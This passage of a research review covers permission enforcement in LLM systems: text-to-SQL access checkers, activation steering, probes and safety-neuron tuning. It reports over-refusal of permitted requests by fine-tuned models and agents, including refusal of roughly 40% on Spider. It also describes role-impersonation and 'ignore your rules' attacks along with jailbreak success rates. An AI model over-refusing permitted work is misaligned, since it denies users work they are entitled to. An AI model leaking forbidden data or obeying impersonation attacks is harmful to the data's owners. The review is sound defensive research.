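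The split between false permits and over-refusals is less certain. Klisura and colleagues' false-permit rates for BIRD, broken down by policy length, don't match their recall figures. For the prompted and paired designs, they would match if precision and recall described permits instead of refusals. The two error counts would then swap, so on BIRD the fine-tuned model would have about 314 false permits and 96 over-refusals, and the pair 130 and 65. Either way, the pair makes fewer errors of both kinds on BIRD, and the fine-tuned model makes fewer of both kinds on Spider.

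### How much depends on the checker

The checker in these results is GPT-4o-mini, a commercial OpenAI model from 2024, not a second copy of Mistral or Llama. When Mistral checks its own queries, F1 drops to 0.661 on Spider and 0.654 on BIRD. Both scores are below fine-tuned Mistral's and about what a system would get by giving every request the same response. When Llama checks its own queries, it scores 0.656 on Spider, far below fine-tuned Llama, and 0.671 on BIRD, slightly above it. When an open 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 checks Mistral's queries, the scores are 0.817 and 0.812.

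The experiment compares a small model trained for the task with a more capable model that had no such training. The result on BIRD shows that a capable general-purpose checker works better on unfamiliar databases than a small model trained for the task. It doesn't show that keeping the checker separate caused the difference, and a fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini might have done better than either.

GPT-4o-mini's results are a cleaner test of separation, because the same model does the whole job alone in one setup and plays both parts in the other. Without worked examples, splitting the job raised F1 from 0.797 to 0.877 on Spider and from 0.701 to 0.852 on BIRD. With worked examples, splitting it lowered F1 from 0.832 to 0.775 on Spider and from 0.780 to 0.720 on BIRD. Klisura and colleagues write that the pair consistently outperforms the single model, but the two results with worked examples contradict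 this.

Almheiri and colleagues, whose twenty-role experiment appears in the previous section, compared a single fine-tuned Llama with systems in which a separate classifier, also trained, makes the access decision. On requests adapted from existing instructions, the single Llama decided correctly 75% of the time. Using a second Llama as the classifier raised accuracy to 79%, and using ModernBERT, a much smaller model that classifies text but doesn't write it, raised it to 92%. With another organisational structure, the single Llama scored 80% and both classifiers scored 87%. On invented office requests, a separate Llama classifier raised accuracy from 89% to 97%.

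The classifiers still scored higher on roles absent from training. In the first of these tests, ModernBERT scored 93% and the single Llama 72%. This suggests that separating the decision from the answer can help even when both designs have the same training data. But these are single runs with one base model, and the gain was uneven. With the second organisational structure, all three systems allowed 26 to 27% of forbidden requests, so the classifiers improved only by refusing fewer permitted requests. A separate Llama was also worse than the single one at rejecting malformed role names.

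### Why the fine-tuned models over-refuse

*Benchmarking Text-to-SQL under Role-Based Access Control* (Fei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports an independent test of how well such training transfers. A language model generated realistic roles for 53 databases, with permissions for each column and operation, and human reviewers accepted or rejected them. The researchers then fine-tuned two open models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, on Spider questions with roles of this kind.

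Refusals transferred fairly well. The 14-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5, refused 93% of forbidden requests on Spider, 87% on BIRD and 89% on LiveSQLBench, a harder set modelled on business workloads. The smaller model refused almost none before training, but 91% on Spider and 79% on BIRD afterwards. However, over-refusals made up about 20% of all requests on Spider, so both models refused roughly 40% of the permitted ones. They also refused more than a third of permitted requests on BIRD, and Qwen2.5 refused well over half on LiveSQLBench.

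Fei and colleagues conclude that the models became biased towards refusal instead of learning to reason about access in general. That is a little harsh, since Qwen refused forbidden BIRD requests more than twice as often as permitted ones. It seems to have learned something about permissions, but not enough to be useful on a new database.

GPT-5, a more capable model that was not fine-tuned and had only the policy in its prompt, balanced violations and over-refusals better than fine-tuned Qwen. OpenAI has since superseded GPT-5. On BIRD, violations made up 10.5% of GPT-5's responses and over-refusals 0.7%, compared with 9.1% and 12.1% for Qwen. On LiveSQLBench, GPT-5 had more violations than Qwen (17.8% against 9.4%) but far fewer over-refusals (4.5% against 15.8%). A company that cares only about violations might still prefer the fine-tuned model there.

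Longer policies make every design less accurate. Klisura and colleagues grouped the BIRD policies by length, from short ones averaging about 2,700 characters to long ones averaging 22,700. Between the short and long groups, F1 fell from 0.81 to 0.63 for GPT-4o-mini prompted with worked examples, from 0.90 to 0.69 when GPT-4o-mini also served as a separate checker, and from 0.77 to 0.55 for fine-tuned Mistral. The 0.55 may be too high, because the published precision and recall give an F1 of 0.46.

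The fine-tuned model may perform poorly partly because the researchers cut off its training inputs at 4,096 tokens. A long policy would probably exceed that limit even without the question and the database description. A simple fix could be to train on longer inputs, or to have ordinary software select the policy lines that concern the current user. Fei and colleagues found a similar decline with more complex queries, where violations became more common as questions required the model to combine more tables.

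Written reasoning also affects accuracy. On Spider, removing it lowered F1 from 0.832 to 0.743 for a single prompted GPT-4o-mini, and from 0.877 to 0.798 when GPT-4o-mini served as both generator and checker. Klisura and colleagues' fine-tuned models didn't write out any reasoning, because their training examples went straight to the query or the refusal. Adding a written permission check, which they didn't try, might close some of the gap on BIRD. Their experiment therefore tests a fairly basic form of built-in control.

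### Better queries from the fine-tuned model

A system can make good access decisions and still be useless if its queries return the wrong data. Klisura and colleagues therefore measured execution accuracy, the share of correctly permitted requests for which the query returns the right result. Here fine-tuning has a large advantage over the untrained generators:

| System | Spider | BIRD |
|---|---|---|
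| Mistral with a checker | 23.2% | 9.9% |
| Mistral, fine-tuned | 75.6% | 34.2% |
| Llama with a checker | 33.3% | 15.5% |
| Llama, fine-tuned | 68.6% | 25.5% |

The fine-tuned models were trained to write SQL as well as to refuse, so this comparison partly measures SQL skill. Adding worked examples to the prompt closed most of the gap for Llama with a checker, which then reached 61.2% on Spider and 26.7% on BIRD. The examples helped Mistral much less.

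These results suggest following a fine-tuned generator with a separate checker. This would keep the generator's better queries, and the checker could catch false permits on unfamiliar databases, but it couldn't undo the generator's over-refusals. A developer could avoid those by training the generator only to write SQL and leaving every refusal to the checker. Klisura and colleagues recommend hybrid systems in general terms but did not test one of this kind.

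### A program as the checker

The labels in this experiment came from a program that compared tables and columns with permissions. The same kind of program could check the generated SQL without a second language model. If it parses the query correctly and the permissions are right, it would block every query that touches a forbidden column, regardless of the policy's length or how unfamiliar the database is. When a company can write its policy formally, such a program is a much stronger alternative to fine-tuning than GPT-4o-mini is.

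But a deterministic check doesn't make the whole system accurate. Suppose Bob, the junior analyst, asks a question that permitted columns could answer, but the generator writes a query that also uses a forbidden one. The program will block the query, and Bob will get no answer. Fei and colleagues point out that a database's own permission check can't detect whether the generator missed a permitted query.

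The opposite problem is a wrong answer that leaks nothing directly. Fei and colleagues tried removing forbidden columns from the database description given to the model. For GPT-5-mini on BIRD, this raised the violation rate from 12.7% to 26.8%. In about two-thirds of the violations, however, the query used only permitted columns to answer a question that needed forbidden ones. The user may mistake the result of such a query for the correct answer.

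*Policy-Conditioned Constrained Decoding for Column-Level Access Control in Text-to-SQL* (Miyamoto, Xin and Yamana, 2026) describes PCC-SQL, a system that applies a deterministic rule while the model is still writing the query. It tracks the model's position in the query's grammar and blocks any next token that would break the policy. The policy can treat a column differently depending on whether the query displays it, filters by it or aggregates it. For example, Bob might be allowed to see the average revenue per client but not the revenue of each one.

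In tests with three open models on three benchmarks, PCC-SQL leaked nothing. Its coverage was up to 88.7% on one benchmark, and it used at most 10% more tokens than direct prompting. Its guarantee applies to single queries in the part of SQL it supports, so it wouldn't stop Bob from subtracting one permitted total from another to find a client's revenue.

Early refusal can also save time, even if the database makes the final decision. Klisura and colleagues simulated an agent that tries up to three times to repair a failed query. Across 2,000 requests, it made 5,168 model calls and averaged 4.4 seconds per request. An agent that checked permissions first made 2,734 calls and averaged 0.5 seconds. The saving comes from checking before generation, which a program outside the model can also do.

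### Permissions that are harder to write down

Many workplace rules depend on facts other than table and column names. Klisura and colleagues also used OrgAccess, a benchmark of organisational permissions in which the correct response to each request is full access, partial access or rejection. Easy requests involve one permission, medium ones three and hard ones five. Partial access is the closest match in these experiments to the limited overview Bob was supposed to get.

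GPT-4o-mini performed poorly, with an F1, averaged over the three responses, of 0.29 on easy requests and 0.20 on hard ones. Adding a checking step raised these scores to 0.38 and 0.25. For partial access alone, F1 rose from 0.03 to 0.12 on easy requests and from 0.04 to 0.06 on hard ones. The checking step came with explicit rules for choosing among the three responses, so the improvement may come as much from the rules as from the separation. The test did not include any fine-tuned models.

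Newer models still have trouble with organisational permissions, but for a different reason. *DEPUTYBENCH* (Zhao and Lin, 2026) tested 11 model configurations on 100 pairs of workplace scenarios. The request is the same in both scenarios of a pair, but a company record makes it permitted in one and forbidden in the other. In one example, an agent has to pay an invoice to a new recipient and may open the recipient's confidential bank details only if the company has verified them. An agent that opens the details and then finds that verification failed has broken the rule, even if it refuses to pay.

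GPT-6.2 Astra handled both scenarios correctly in 59.8% of pairs, Gemini 4 Neon in 59.3% and Claude Opus 5.5 in 27.3%. Zhao and Lin chose tasks partly by how models performed on them, so the pattern of errors is more informative than the totals. Gemini never carried out a forbidden action, but it read protected records too early in about a third of the forbidden scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra rarely read records too early, but it explicitly refused or deferred 32% of permitted requests. Across all 11 configurations, 78.3% of violations were premature reads, and only 9.3% were wrong decisions made after the model had gathered enough evidence.

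### Does a separate checker lose context?

Li, Huang and colleagues argued in the position paper that an external module has trouble capturing all of the main model's knowledge. In Klisura and colleagues' experiment, the checker received only the SQL query, the user's identity and the policy, not the user's question or the description of the database. It still made fewer errors on BIRD than the fine-tuned models, which received all of these except the finished query. For rules about tables and columns, the proposed query contains nearly everything the decision depends on.

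The paired design instead loses context at the generator, which doesn't receive the policy and so can't look for a permitted way to answer the question. Developers can fix this by giving the policy to both models, though this makes the prompt longer. This problem is a reason to give the main model information about permissions, but the separate checker can still make the final decision.

Zhao and Lin's results also give reason to doubt that the main model already holds the relevant context. Their agents had to find the deciding facts in company records, and often opened a protected record before looking for them. In a separate set of 12 tasks with protected records, Zhao and Lin added a short checklist that named the policy and the conditions to confirm, but didn't reveal whether those conditions held. Across the four models tested, the share of pairs handled correctly rose from 31–86% to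 97–100%. The models could apply the rules, but didn't reliably apply them in time without a reminder. An external module that stores the conditions for each record could supply the same reminder, or block the read until the agent has met them.

Having the context doesn't guarantee good judgement either. *CI-Work* (2026) gave nine models workplace tasks that mixed information the task required with sensitive information the models shouldn't pass on. Violation rates ranged from 15.8% to 50.9%.

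The argument about lost context is most plausible for rules that depend on the purpose of a request or on earlier parts of the conversation. If Alice, the senior manager, may see client names for a board meeting but not for a personal project, a checker can't tell the two apart from the database query alone. None of these experiments uses rules about purpose to compare a fine-tuned model with a checker that receives the whole conversation.

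## Can permissions be enforced on the model's hidden states?

The position paper's case for built-in control assumes that the main model holds context it can't easily pass to a checker. The hidden states are the natural place to look for that context. If they differ with the user's permissions, a developer could monitor them for signs of a forbidden answer, or alter them so that the model gives a more limited one, without changing the model's weights.

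*ControlNET* (Yao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tests permission checks on hidden states using questions from four groups of hospital staff: medical practitioners, accountants, logistics administrators and human resources managers. The system stores the hidden states produced by each group's past legitimate questions and rejects a new question if its hidden state is too far from them. A forbidden question was farther away than a permitted one about 91% of the time, but only 67 to 72% of the decisions to accept or reject were correct. Yao and colleagues attribute this to the similarity between the different roles' documents.

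Their plots show a separate cluster of hidden states for each role. But accountants and doctors ask about different things, so the clusters may reflect only the topic. If so, they would not distinguish Alice from Bob, who ask for the same report in the same words.

### The same question under different permissions

In *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by keeping the question fixed and varying the permission. They used five company departments and three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. In the middle layers, the hidden states for the last token formed a separate cluster for each department. In *PERMIT*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found similar clusters for the hospital roles in two models. The two papers share most of their authors, so they aren't independent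 confirmation.

A model computes the same hidden states whenever it receives the same input, so its hidden states can differ by permission only if the input does. In PERMIT, the input included a system prompt that stated the user's access level. The clusters therefore show that different system prompts lead to different hidden states, which is probably true of almost any set of system prompts. For example, five prompts that each ask for answers in the style of a different novelist might well produce five clusters too.

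There is some evidence that the clusters reflect more than this. Sun and colleagues compared 20 permission conditions and found that permissions with similar rules shifted the hidden states in similar directions, and that stronger permissions shifted them further. But similar rules also tend to have similar wording. A better test would be to describe each permission in several very different ways and check whether the hidden states still group by permission.

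A probe (a simple classifier that reads hidden states) may also appear to work because it is picking up on the length of the text. In *Unread or Unenforced?*, a study of safety classifiers, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to detect harmful content in disguised text. It seemed to work for 17 of 19 disguises in one model, but for only 6 after they controlled for length. Even a hidden state that resembles those produced by a manager's requests doesn't prove that a manager is asking. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) found in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that models' internal representation of who is speaking depends more on a text's style than on its official label.

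### Steering towards an average

Activation-Space Anchored Access Control (AAAC), the method of Zhang, Sun and colleagues, begins by choosing layers. For each layer, they train a probe to predict the department from the hidden state and record its accuracy on new examples. They add a measure of how tight and distinct the clusters are, the average of

$$\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

where a is a point's distance from others in its own cluster and b its distance from those in another cluster. The layers with the highest totals were 11 to 13 in Llama3-8B, 16 to 18 in Gemma-7B and 19 to 21 in Qwen3-8B. ControlNet did better with early layers, but its layer test used attacks such as attempts to extract the system prompt, not requests from the wrong role. Such attacks often have unusual wording, which early layers may represent more directly.

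For each permission p and chosen layer l, the method then averages the hidden states over a set of sample questions. The result is a single point, the anchor c_p. When a user with permission p asks something, the software computes a risk score from the distance between the current hidden state h and that anchor:

$$S_{risk} = \sum_{l} w_l \,\big\| h^{(l)} - c_p^{(l)} \big\|_2$$

The weights w_l determine how much each layer counts. Two thresholds decide what happens next:

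- If the score is at or below the lower threshold, the model answers normally.
- If it lies between the thresholds, the software steers the hidden state and lets the model continue.
- If it is above the upper threshold, the model refuses.

Zhang and colleagues set the lower threshold so that 95% of authorised examples fall below it. About one permitted request in 20 will therefore be steered or refused. They chose the upper threshold for the best balance of precision and recall in detecting violations.

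The steering formula pulls the hidden state towards the user's anchor and pushes it away from the anchors of permissions the user lacks:

$$\hat h = h + \alpha\,(c_p - h) - \beta \sum_{j \in \text{unauthorised}} (c_j - h)$$

The default strengths are α = 0.6 for the pull and β = 0.02 for the push. For an employee who belongs to one of the five departments and has no access to the other four, the formula simplifies to

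$$\hat h = 0.48\,h + 0.6\,c_p - 0.02\,(c_1 + c_2 + c_3 + c_4)$$

So less than half of the original hidden state remains, and most of the rest comes from an average that is the same for every question. At best, the anchor moves the model towards the kind of answer the department usually gets. It doesn't list which facts the department may see.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on a synthetic set of 11,000 company questions. The table compares a prompt that doesn't mention permissions, a prompt that states the department's access rules, and AAAC, in that order.

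| Model | Violation rate | Successful role impersonation |
|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 2.5 / 2.1 / 0.7% | 90.3 / 27.8 / 9.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 4.7 / 1.8 / 0.9% | 91.7 / 27.8 / 10.1% |
| Gemma-7B | 3.6 / 3.3 / 0.5% | 89.4 / 31.0 / 8.4% |

The paper reports reductions of up to 86.5% in violations and 90.7% in successful attacks, measured against the plain prompt. AAAC also improved substantially on the prompt that states the policy, cutting violations by 50 to 85% and successful attacks by 64 to 73%. Responses were 10 to 25% slower than with the plain prompt. About one in eleven impersonation attempts still worked, and an employee can try more than once.

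The violation rate is hard to interpret because it measures how often restricted terms appear in the output, not how many forbidden requests the model answers. This probably explains why models with no information about the permissions scored below 5%. Bob's overview could reveal a secret, such as that the company's largest customer is about to leave, without using a restricted term. A refusal that mentioned a restricted term would count as a violation even if it revealed nothing.

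The tests of steering strength also raise doubts about what produces the improvement. In the test of the pull towards the user's anchor, the violation rate was 1.3% both with no pull and at the default strength. In the test of the push away from forbidden anchors, it was 2.0% both with no push and at the default. The default settings appear to be the same in both tests, so the gap between 1.3% and 2.0% suggests that random variation is about as large as the effect Zhang and colleagues were looking for. Some of AAAC's benefit may come from refusing requests with high risk scores, which needs no steering.

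Having one anchor per permission also limits the method. If Alice may see both finance and legal documents, her questions would fall into at least two groups, and their average might lie between the groups, far from any real question. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that overlapping permissions may cause trouble and suggest using several anchors for each permission.

### PERMIT changes only a few directions

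PERMIT alters the hidden state more selectively. Sun and colleagues ran each question with and without a permission prompt, subtracted one hidden state from the other, and looked for the directions along which these differences varied most. In Qwen2.5-7B, whose hidden states have 3,584 dimensions, 13 directions accounted for 80% of the variation, 56 for 90%, and 162 for 95%. In Llama3.1-8B, whose hidden states have 4,096 dimensions, 17 directions accounted for 80%.

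Whatever the prompts were about, the differences could span at most 20 directions if they depended only on which of the 20 permission prompts the model received. Sun and colleagues don't compare the permission prompts with 20 unrelated ones, so the result doesn't show that permission differences span unusually few directions. The result does make it plausible that a small intervention could imitate the effect of a permission prompt.

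PERMIT doesn't use the 13 directions themselves. It learns a new set of 32 directions at layer 20 by training on examples of correct answers, while the original model stays frozen. The directions form the rows of a matrix R, which all permissions share. The intervention has three steps. It projects the hidden state h onto these directions to get z = Rh, changes z according to the user's permission k, and adds the change back to h:

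$$h' = h + \alpha R^{\top}\big(\psi_k(z) - z\big)$$

The strength α is 0.5 in the main experiments. In the offset form, the change is

$$\psi_k(z) = W_k z + b_k$$

where W_k and b_k are a small matrix and vector learned for each permission. Suppose that the hidden state has only three numbers, (4, 1, 2), and that the subspace is the first coordinate. Then z = 4. With W = 0.2 and b = 0, the offset form gives 0.2 × 4 = 0.8, a change of −3.2. At a strength of 0.5, the intervention adds half of that, −1.6, so the new hidden state is (2.4, 1, 2). The other two coordinates stay the same, so information that depends only on them passes through this layer unaltered.

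The gated form multiplies each coordinate of z by a number between 0 and 1:

$$\psi_k(z) = \sigma(W_k z + b_k) \odot z$$

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and ⊙ means multiplying coordinate by coordinate. With the same values, the gate is σ(0.8) ≈ 0.69, which turns 4 into 2.76. Adding half of that change gives (3.38, 1, 2). At this strength, the gated form cannot remove more than half of a coordinate, whereas the offset form can reduce it to zero or reverse its sign. This may be why the offset form controlled leakage better.

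At run time, PERMIT gives the model the question and the documents but no permission prompt. Software selects W_k and b_k from the permission it receives. If that permission comes from the login system, Bob can't load the administrator's matrix by writing that he is an administrator, as with the LoRA additions in Permissioned LLMs. This provides some of the insulation proposed in the position paper, but Bob's text still affects the hidden state that the matrix acts on.

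### Less leakage, measured by matching strings

Sun and colleagues tested PERMIT on the hospital data from ControlNet, after adding four permission levels for each role. In one example, a user asks for a patient's name, age, telephone number, identity number and other personal details. At the lowest level, the user learns only that the visit concerned a health matter. The next level gives the patient's age, sex and symptoms, the third adds the name, and the highest adds the address and telephone number but still omits the identity number. These graded answers are much closer than a plain refusal to the overview that Bob was supposed to get.

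In the table, leakage is the share of answers that contain a forbidden fact. F1 measures how well the facts in the answer match the facts the user is allowed to see, so it can't be compared with the F1 scores for refusals in the previous section.

| Method | Llama3.1-8B, leakage / F1 | Qwen2.5-7B, leakage / F1 |
|---|---|---|
| No permissions in the prompt | 96.8% / 0.853 | 97.0% / 0.773 |
| Policy in the prompt | 9.0% / 0.832 | 42.2% / 0.538 |
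| ControlNet | 1.0% / 0.616 | 17.7% / 0.617 |
| PERMIT, gated | 0.1% / 0.819 | 11.0% / 0.711 |
| PERMIT, offset | 0.0% / 0.828 | 2.5% / 0.804 |

The offset form reduced leakage in Llama from 9.0% under the prompted policy to 0.0%, with almost no loss in F1. In Qwen, it reduced leakage from 42.2% to 2.5% and raised F1 from 0.538 to 0.804. ControlNet also reduced leakage, but its answers left out many of the permitted facts. Sun and colleagues used a version that steers the model towards refusals or safe answers, which puts ControlNet at a disadvantage because the task often calls for partial answers.

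The comparison with prompting isn't quite fair either, because PERMIT learned from about 2,400 examples at each permission level and the prompted model was given none. Comparing PERMIT with an ordinary LoRA model trained on the same examples would show whether modifying the hidden state along a few directions works better than changing the weights. Sun and colleagues didn't include that comparison, or one with AAAC, although they cite it.

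An answer counts as a leak when it contains a string that matches a forbidden field. This is a better measure than AAAC's because it checks each answer for the actual facts. But it would miss an age of 35 disclosed as "in her mid-thirties", or a telephone number spelled out in words. The perfect score comes from only about 300 examples at each permission level, so the true leak rate at any one level could be as high as 1%.

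The forbidden facts in these records sit in labelled fields, so ordinary software could delete the identity number before the model received the record, and the model couldn't repeat it. Sun and colleagues reasonably object that removing fields doesn't stop a model from inferring or combining sensitive information. But their experiment detects leaks by string matching, which would miss most such inferences, so it can't show that PERMIT prevents them.

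PERMIT also leaked little when prompts told the model to ignore its rules or pretend that the user was an administrator. In Llama, leakage under these attacks was 1.0% with the offset form, compared with 14.0% for the prompted policy and 7.8% for ControlNet. But the attacks seem better suited to a policy written in a prompt, which PERMIT doesn't have. An attacker who knew about the intervention might look for a question that keeps the forbidden fact outside the 32 directions. Sun and colleagues say they don't aim to provide formal security guarantees and that stronger attackers may succeed. They recommend adding PERMIT to existing access control, not replacing it.

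### Knowing the role is different from judging the request

The clusters in the other two studies seem to conflict with the Chain-of-Authorization plots, which Li, Liu and colleagues made with their biology, chemistry and cybersecurity questions. In those plots, permitted and forbidden requests separated only after the written check. At the end of the prompt, they overlapped in both the unmodified Llama-3.1-8B and the fine-tuned version.

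Zhang and colleagues sorted the hidden states by the permission named in the input, as did Sun and colleagues. Li, Liu and colleagues sorted them by whether the request was allowed, which depends on how the user's label relates to the question. For example, a user with a biology label may ask a biology question but not a chemistry question. The permitted and forbidden groups therefore both include hidden states from users with biology labels, users with chemistry labels and questions on every subject.

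Such groups can overlap even in a model that represents every label perfectly. Suppose, for example, that one number in the hidden state is +1 for a biology question and −1 for a chemistry question, and that another is +1 for a biology label and −1 for a chemistry label. The permitted requests are then at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the forbidden ones at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both groups have the same average, (0, 0), and no straight line separates them. A linear probe could identify the subject or the label without error, but it could not determine whether the request is permitted unless the model also computed something further, such as the product of the two numbers.

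This also explains why users with only a "public" label formed their own cluster in the plots, even in the unmodified model. All their requests were forbidden, so their label alone determined the decision.

The separation after the written check is easy to explain, since the model has just written words such as "match" or "mismatch". The overlap before the check is weaker evidence than it may appear. Li, Liu and colleagues plotted only the last layer, whereas Zhang and colleagues found the clearest clusters in the middle layers. At the end of the prompt, the fine-tuned model is about to write its check, which opens with the same words whether or not the request is allowed. The model may not need the decision yet, or an earlier layer may already contain it. The two-dimensional plots could also hide a difference in the full hidden state.

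The distinction matters for access control because AAAC's risk score depends on whether a hidden state resembles those of a particular department. The score may work when each department has its own subjects and style of answer, but it is a poor guide to whether Alice may open a particular client file, especially if her permission depends on why she wants it. Models also make mistakes when the permissions are listed in the prompt. When Siu and colleagues added a permission list to prompts that already gave the source of each document, then among failures on permitted requests, the share in which the model wrongly reported a missing authorisation rose from 4% to 15%.

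A model may encode whether a disclosure is appropriate and still not act on it. In *Do LLMs Know What Is Private Internally?*, Wang, Xiong and Shu (2026) asked four models whether disclosures were acceptable, such as a doctor discussing a patient's diagnosis with a specialist or with friends at a dinner party. They then trained a probe on the hidden states just before the answer. At the best layer, the probe separated acceptable from unacceptable cases perfectly. But when Llama-3.1-8B had to play a character who knew a secret, it disclosed private information in 42.5% of 200 scenarios. This comparison makes the model look a little worse than it should, because only the probe's prompt explicitly asked for a judgement about privacy.

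Wang and colleagues also found that the models represent the type of information, the recipient and the conditions of sharing along largely independent directions. This fits the idea that a model can encode each fact relevant to a decision without encoding the decision. Steering along all three directions reduced Llama-3.1's leakage on a separate privacy benchmark from 24.1% to 2.6%, but steering along only one raised it to between 53% and 63%. At twice the strength, the combined method eliminated the measured leakage in Llama-3.1 but raised it from 23.7% to 43.3% in the older Llama-2. A company would therefore have to test the intervention again whenever it changed the underlying model.

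## Can a small set of neurons carry the rule?

The position paper's phrase "dedicated neurons" could describe two designs. A developer could reserve part of the model for a restricted ability and switch that part off for some users. Or the developer could find neurons that already influence whether the model refuses, and train only those. Experiments with the second design have studied the refusal of harmful requests rather than permissions, but they show how strongly a few neurons can affect a model's answers.

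### Comparing a model before and after safety training

*Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents an early method for finding safety neurons, whose activity helps produce safe behaviour such as refusing. The researchers trained three models of about 7 billion parameters to follow instructions, then trained a copy of each to prefer harmless answers. This training only rescaled the neurons' activity and left the original weights unchanged, so each neuron kept its meaning and the researchers could compare it across the two versions.

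Both versions then read the same prompts and the same answers. For each neuron i, the researchers computed a change score:

$$S_i = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\big(a_i(t) - a'_i(t)\big)^2}$$

Here N is the number of tokens in the answers, a_i(t) is the neuron's activity at token t before safety training, and a′_i(t) is its activity afterwards. If a neuron's activity at two tokens was 0.1 and 0.3 before training and 0.5 and 0.0 after it, its score is about 0.35. In Llama2, only 876 of 341,248 neurons scored above 0.1.

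A neuron can change without affecting the answer, so Chen and colleagues also tested whether the neurons with the highest scores did affect it. For each token of the answer, they ran the safety-trained version on the text so far and recorded the activity of these neurons. They then copied those values into the version without safety training and let it choose the token.

Copying about 20,000 neurons (5.7% of the neurons in Llama2, 4.4% in Mistral and 2.9% in Gemma) was enough to make the version without safety training much safer. Chen and colleagues report that this restored over 90% of the safety-trained model's safety score, but the version without safety training already had part of that score. Based on the published scores, copying the neurons achieved 102% of the improvement from safety training for Llama2, 97% for Mistral and 81% for Gemma on the main test, and between 67% and 104%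 on three other sets of harmful prompts. Copying the same number of random neurons from the same layers had no effect.

This is good evidence that a small minority of neurons accounts for most of the model's safe behavior. But the neurons didn't make the model safe by themselves, because their activation values came from a safety-trained copy running alongside it. The neurons are also hard to interpret. Some of the highest-ranked ones in Llama2 promote food words, conjunctions or closing brackets. Chen and colleagues say that they found which neurons affect safety but not how, so an auditor would learn little from a list of these neurons about the rule a model follows.

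### The same neurons also help the model to be useful

Chen and colleagues repeated the search with models trained to be helpful instead of harmless. About 15,000 neurons appeared on both lists, but their activity differed between the two kinds of model. Copying the "helpful" activity into the safety-trained models made their answers more helpful and less safe, and copying in the other direction had the opposite effect. The researchers suggest this explains the "alignment tax", the loss of usefulness that often comes with safety training.

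Pan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *NeuronTune*, try to manage this conflict by finding safety neurons and usefulness neurons separately. To find safety neurons, they record each neuron's activity v for a harmful question alone, and its activity v′ when a misleading prompt accompanies the question. The neuron's contribution is

$$C = (v' - v)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial P}{\partial v}\big(v + s\,(v' - v)\big)\,ds$$

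where P is the probability of a safe answer and s moves the activity gradually from v to v′. The score is large if the misleading prompt changes the neuron's activity and that change has a strong effect on P. A similar calculation with harmless questions and good answers identifies the usefulness neurons. NeuronTune then learns a scaling factor for each selected neuron, using a loss that rewards both safety and usefulness, while the model's weights stay frozen.

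In Llama-3.1-8B, this raised the refusal rate for harmful questions with misleading prompts from 10.8% to 49.7%. Refusals of harmless questions rose only from 2% to 3%, but the model still did not refuse about half of the harmful ones. In Qwen2.5-14B, the refusal rate for harmful questions rose from 15.0% to 65.0%.

Changing the number of neurons adjusts how cautious the model is. With 500 usefulness neurons in Llama, increasing the safety neurons from 500 to 2,000 raised refusals of harmful questions from 41% to 84%. It also raised refusals of harmless ones from 1% to 7% and made the answers less varied. A company could in principle load different scaling factors for different users, but these would change the model's caution about harm in general, without encoding a specific rule such as that Bob, the junior analyst, may not see the client list.

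Pan and colleagues found only 64 to 104 neurons in both of their groups, while Chen and colleagues found 15,000. The two studies use different models, methods and group sizes, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that the overlap depends heavily on how researchers define a safety neuron.

### How NeST trains a few neurons

*NeST* (Behrouzi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that, unlike these two, leaves the company with an ordinary model that needs no extra software. The method first looks for neurons that distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones, then trains small changes to those neurons' weights.

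The search begins by running both kinds of prompt through the model and recording each neuron's highest activity anywhere in the prompt. An average over all tokens could hide a strong response to a single harmful phrase. For each layer, NeST trains a linear probe to predict from these values whether the prompt is harmful:

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

The vector h contains the neurons' highest activities, w contains the weights that the probe learns, b is a constant, and σ turns the result into a probability. A large positive w_i means that high activity in neuron i makes the probe more confident that the prompt is harmful. NeST selects neuron i if

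$$\frac{w_i - \mu}{s} > 3 \quad\text{and}\quad w_i > 0$$

where μ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the probe's weights in that layer. In the smallest Llama model tested, the published parameter counts imply that this rule selects roughly 700 of about 262,000 units. Tightening the threshold from 3 to 4 raised the average rate of successful attacks from 1.1% to 3.7%, probably because it left out useful neurons.

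NeST then groups the selected neurons that respond to similar prompts. To choose the number of groups, it uses the same measure of cluster quality that Activation-Space Anchored Access Control (AAAC) uses to choose layers. If no division is clear enough, it puts all the selected neurons in that part of the layer into one group.

During training, the neurons in a group share one change to their incoming weights. If W_i is the column of weights that feeds neuron i, and c(i) is the neuron's group, the new column is

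$$W'_i = W_i + U_{c(i)}$$

Training adjusts only U. Suppose a hidden state has 4,096 numbers and NeST has put 30 neurons into two groups. Training each neuron separately would mean adjusting 122,880 numbers, but training one shared column per group means adjusting only 8,192. The training examples pair harmful requests with refusals and harmless requests with helpful answers.

After training, the developer adds U to the original weights and deletes the extra components. The resulting model has the same size and structure as before, so NeST doesn't slow its calculations, whereas AAAC slowed responses. This supports the position paper's claim about speed. But every user then gets the same model. To treat Alice, the senior manager, and Bob differently, the model would still need their roles in the prompt, or software would have to keep U separate and load it only for some users.

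### From 44.5% to 1.1%

Behrouzi and colleagues tested NeST on ten text models and four models that also accept images. They trained the models on plainly worded harmful requests and tested them on 1,000 new prompts that each disguised a harmful request. They counted an attack as successful if a second model judged the answer unsafe and the answer contained no explicit refusal.

The table shows averages for the ten text models. The last column repeats the test with a different model as the judge.

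| Method | Trained parameters | Successful attacks | With the second judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original models | none | 44.5% | 17.0% |
| Full fine-tuning | 7.6 billion | 1.0% | 3.2% |
| LoRA | 4.1 million | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| NeST | 0.4 million | 1.1% | 3.9% |

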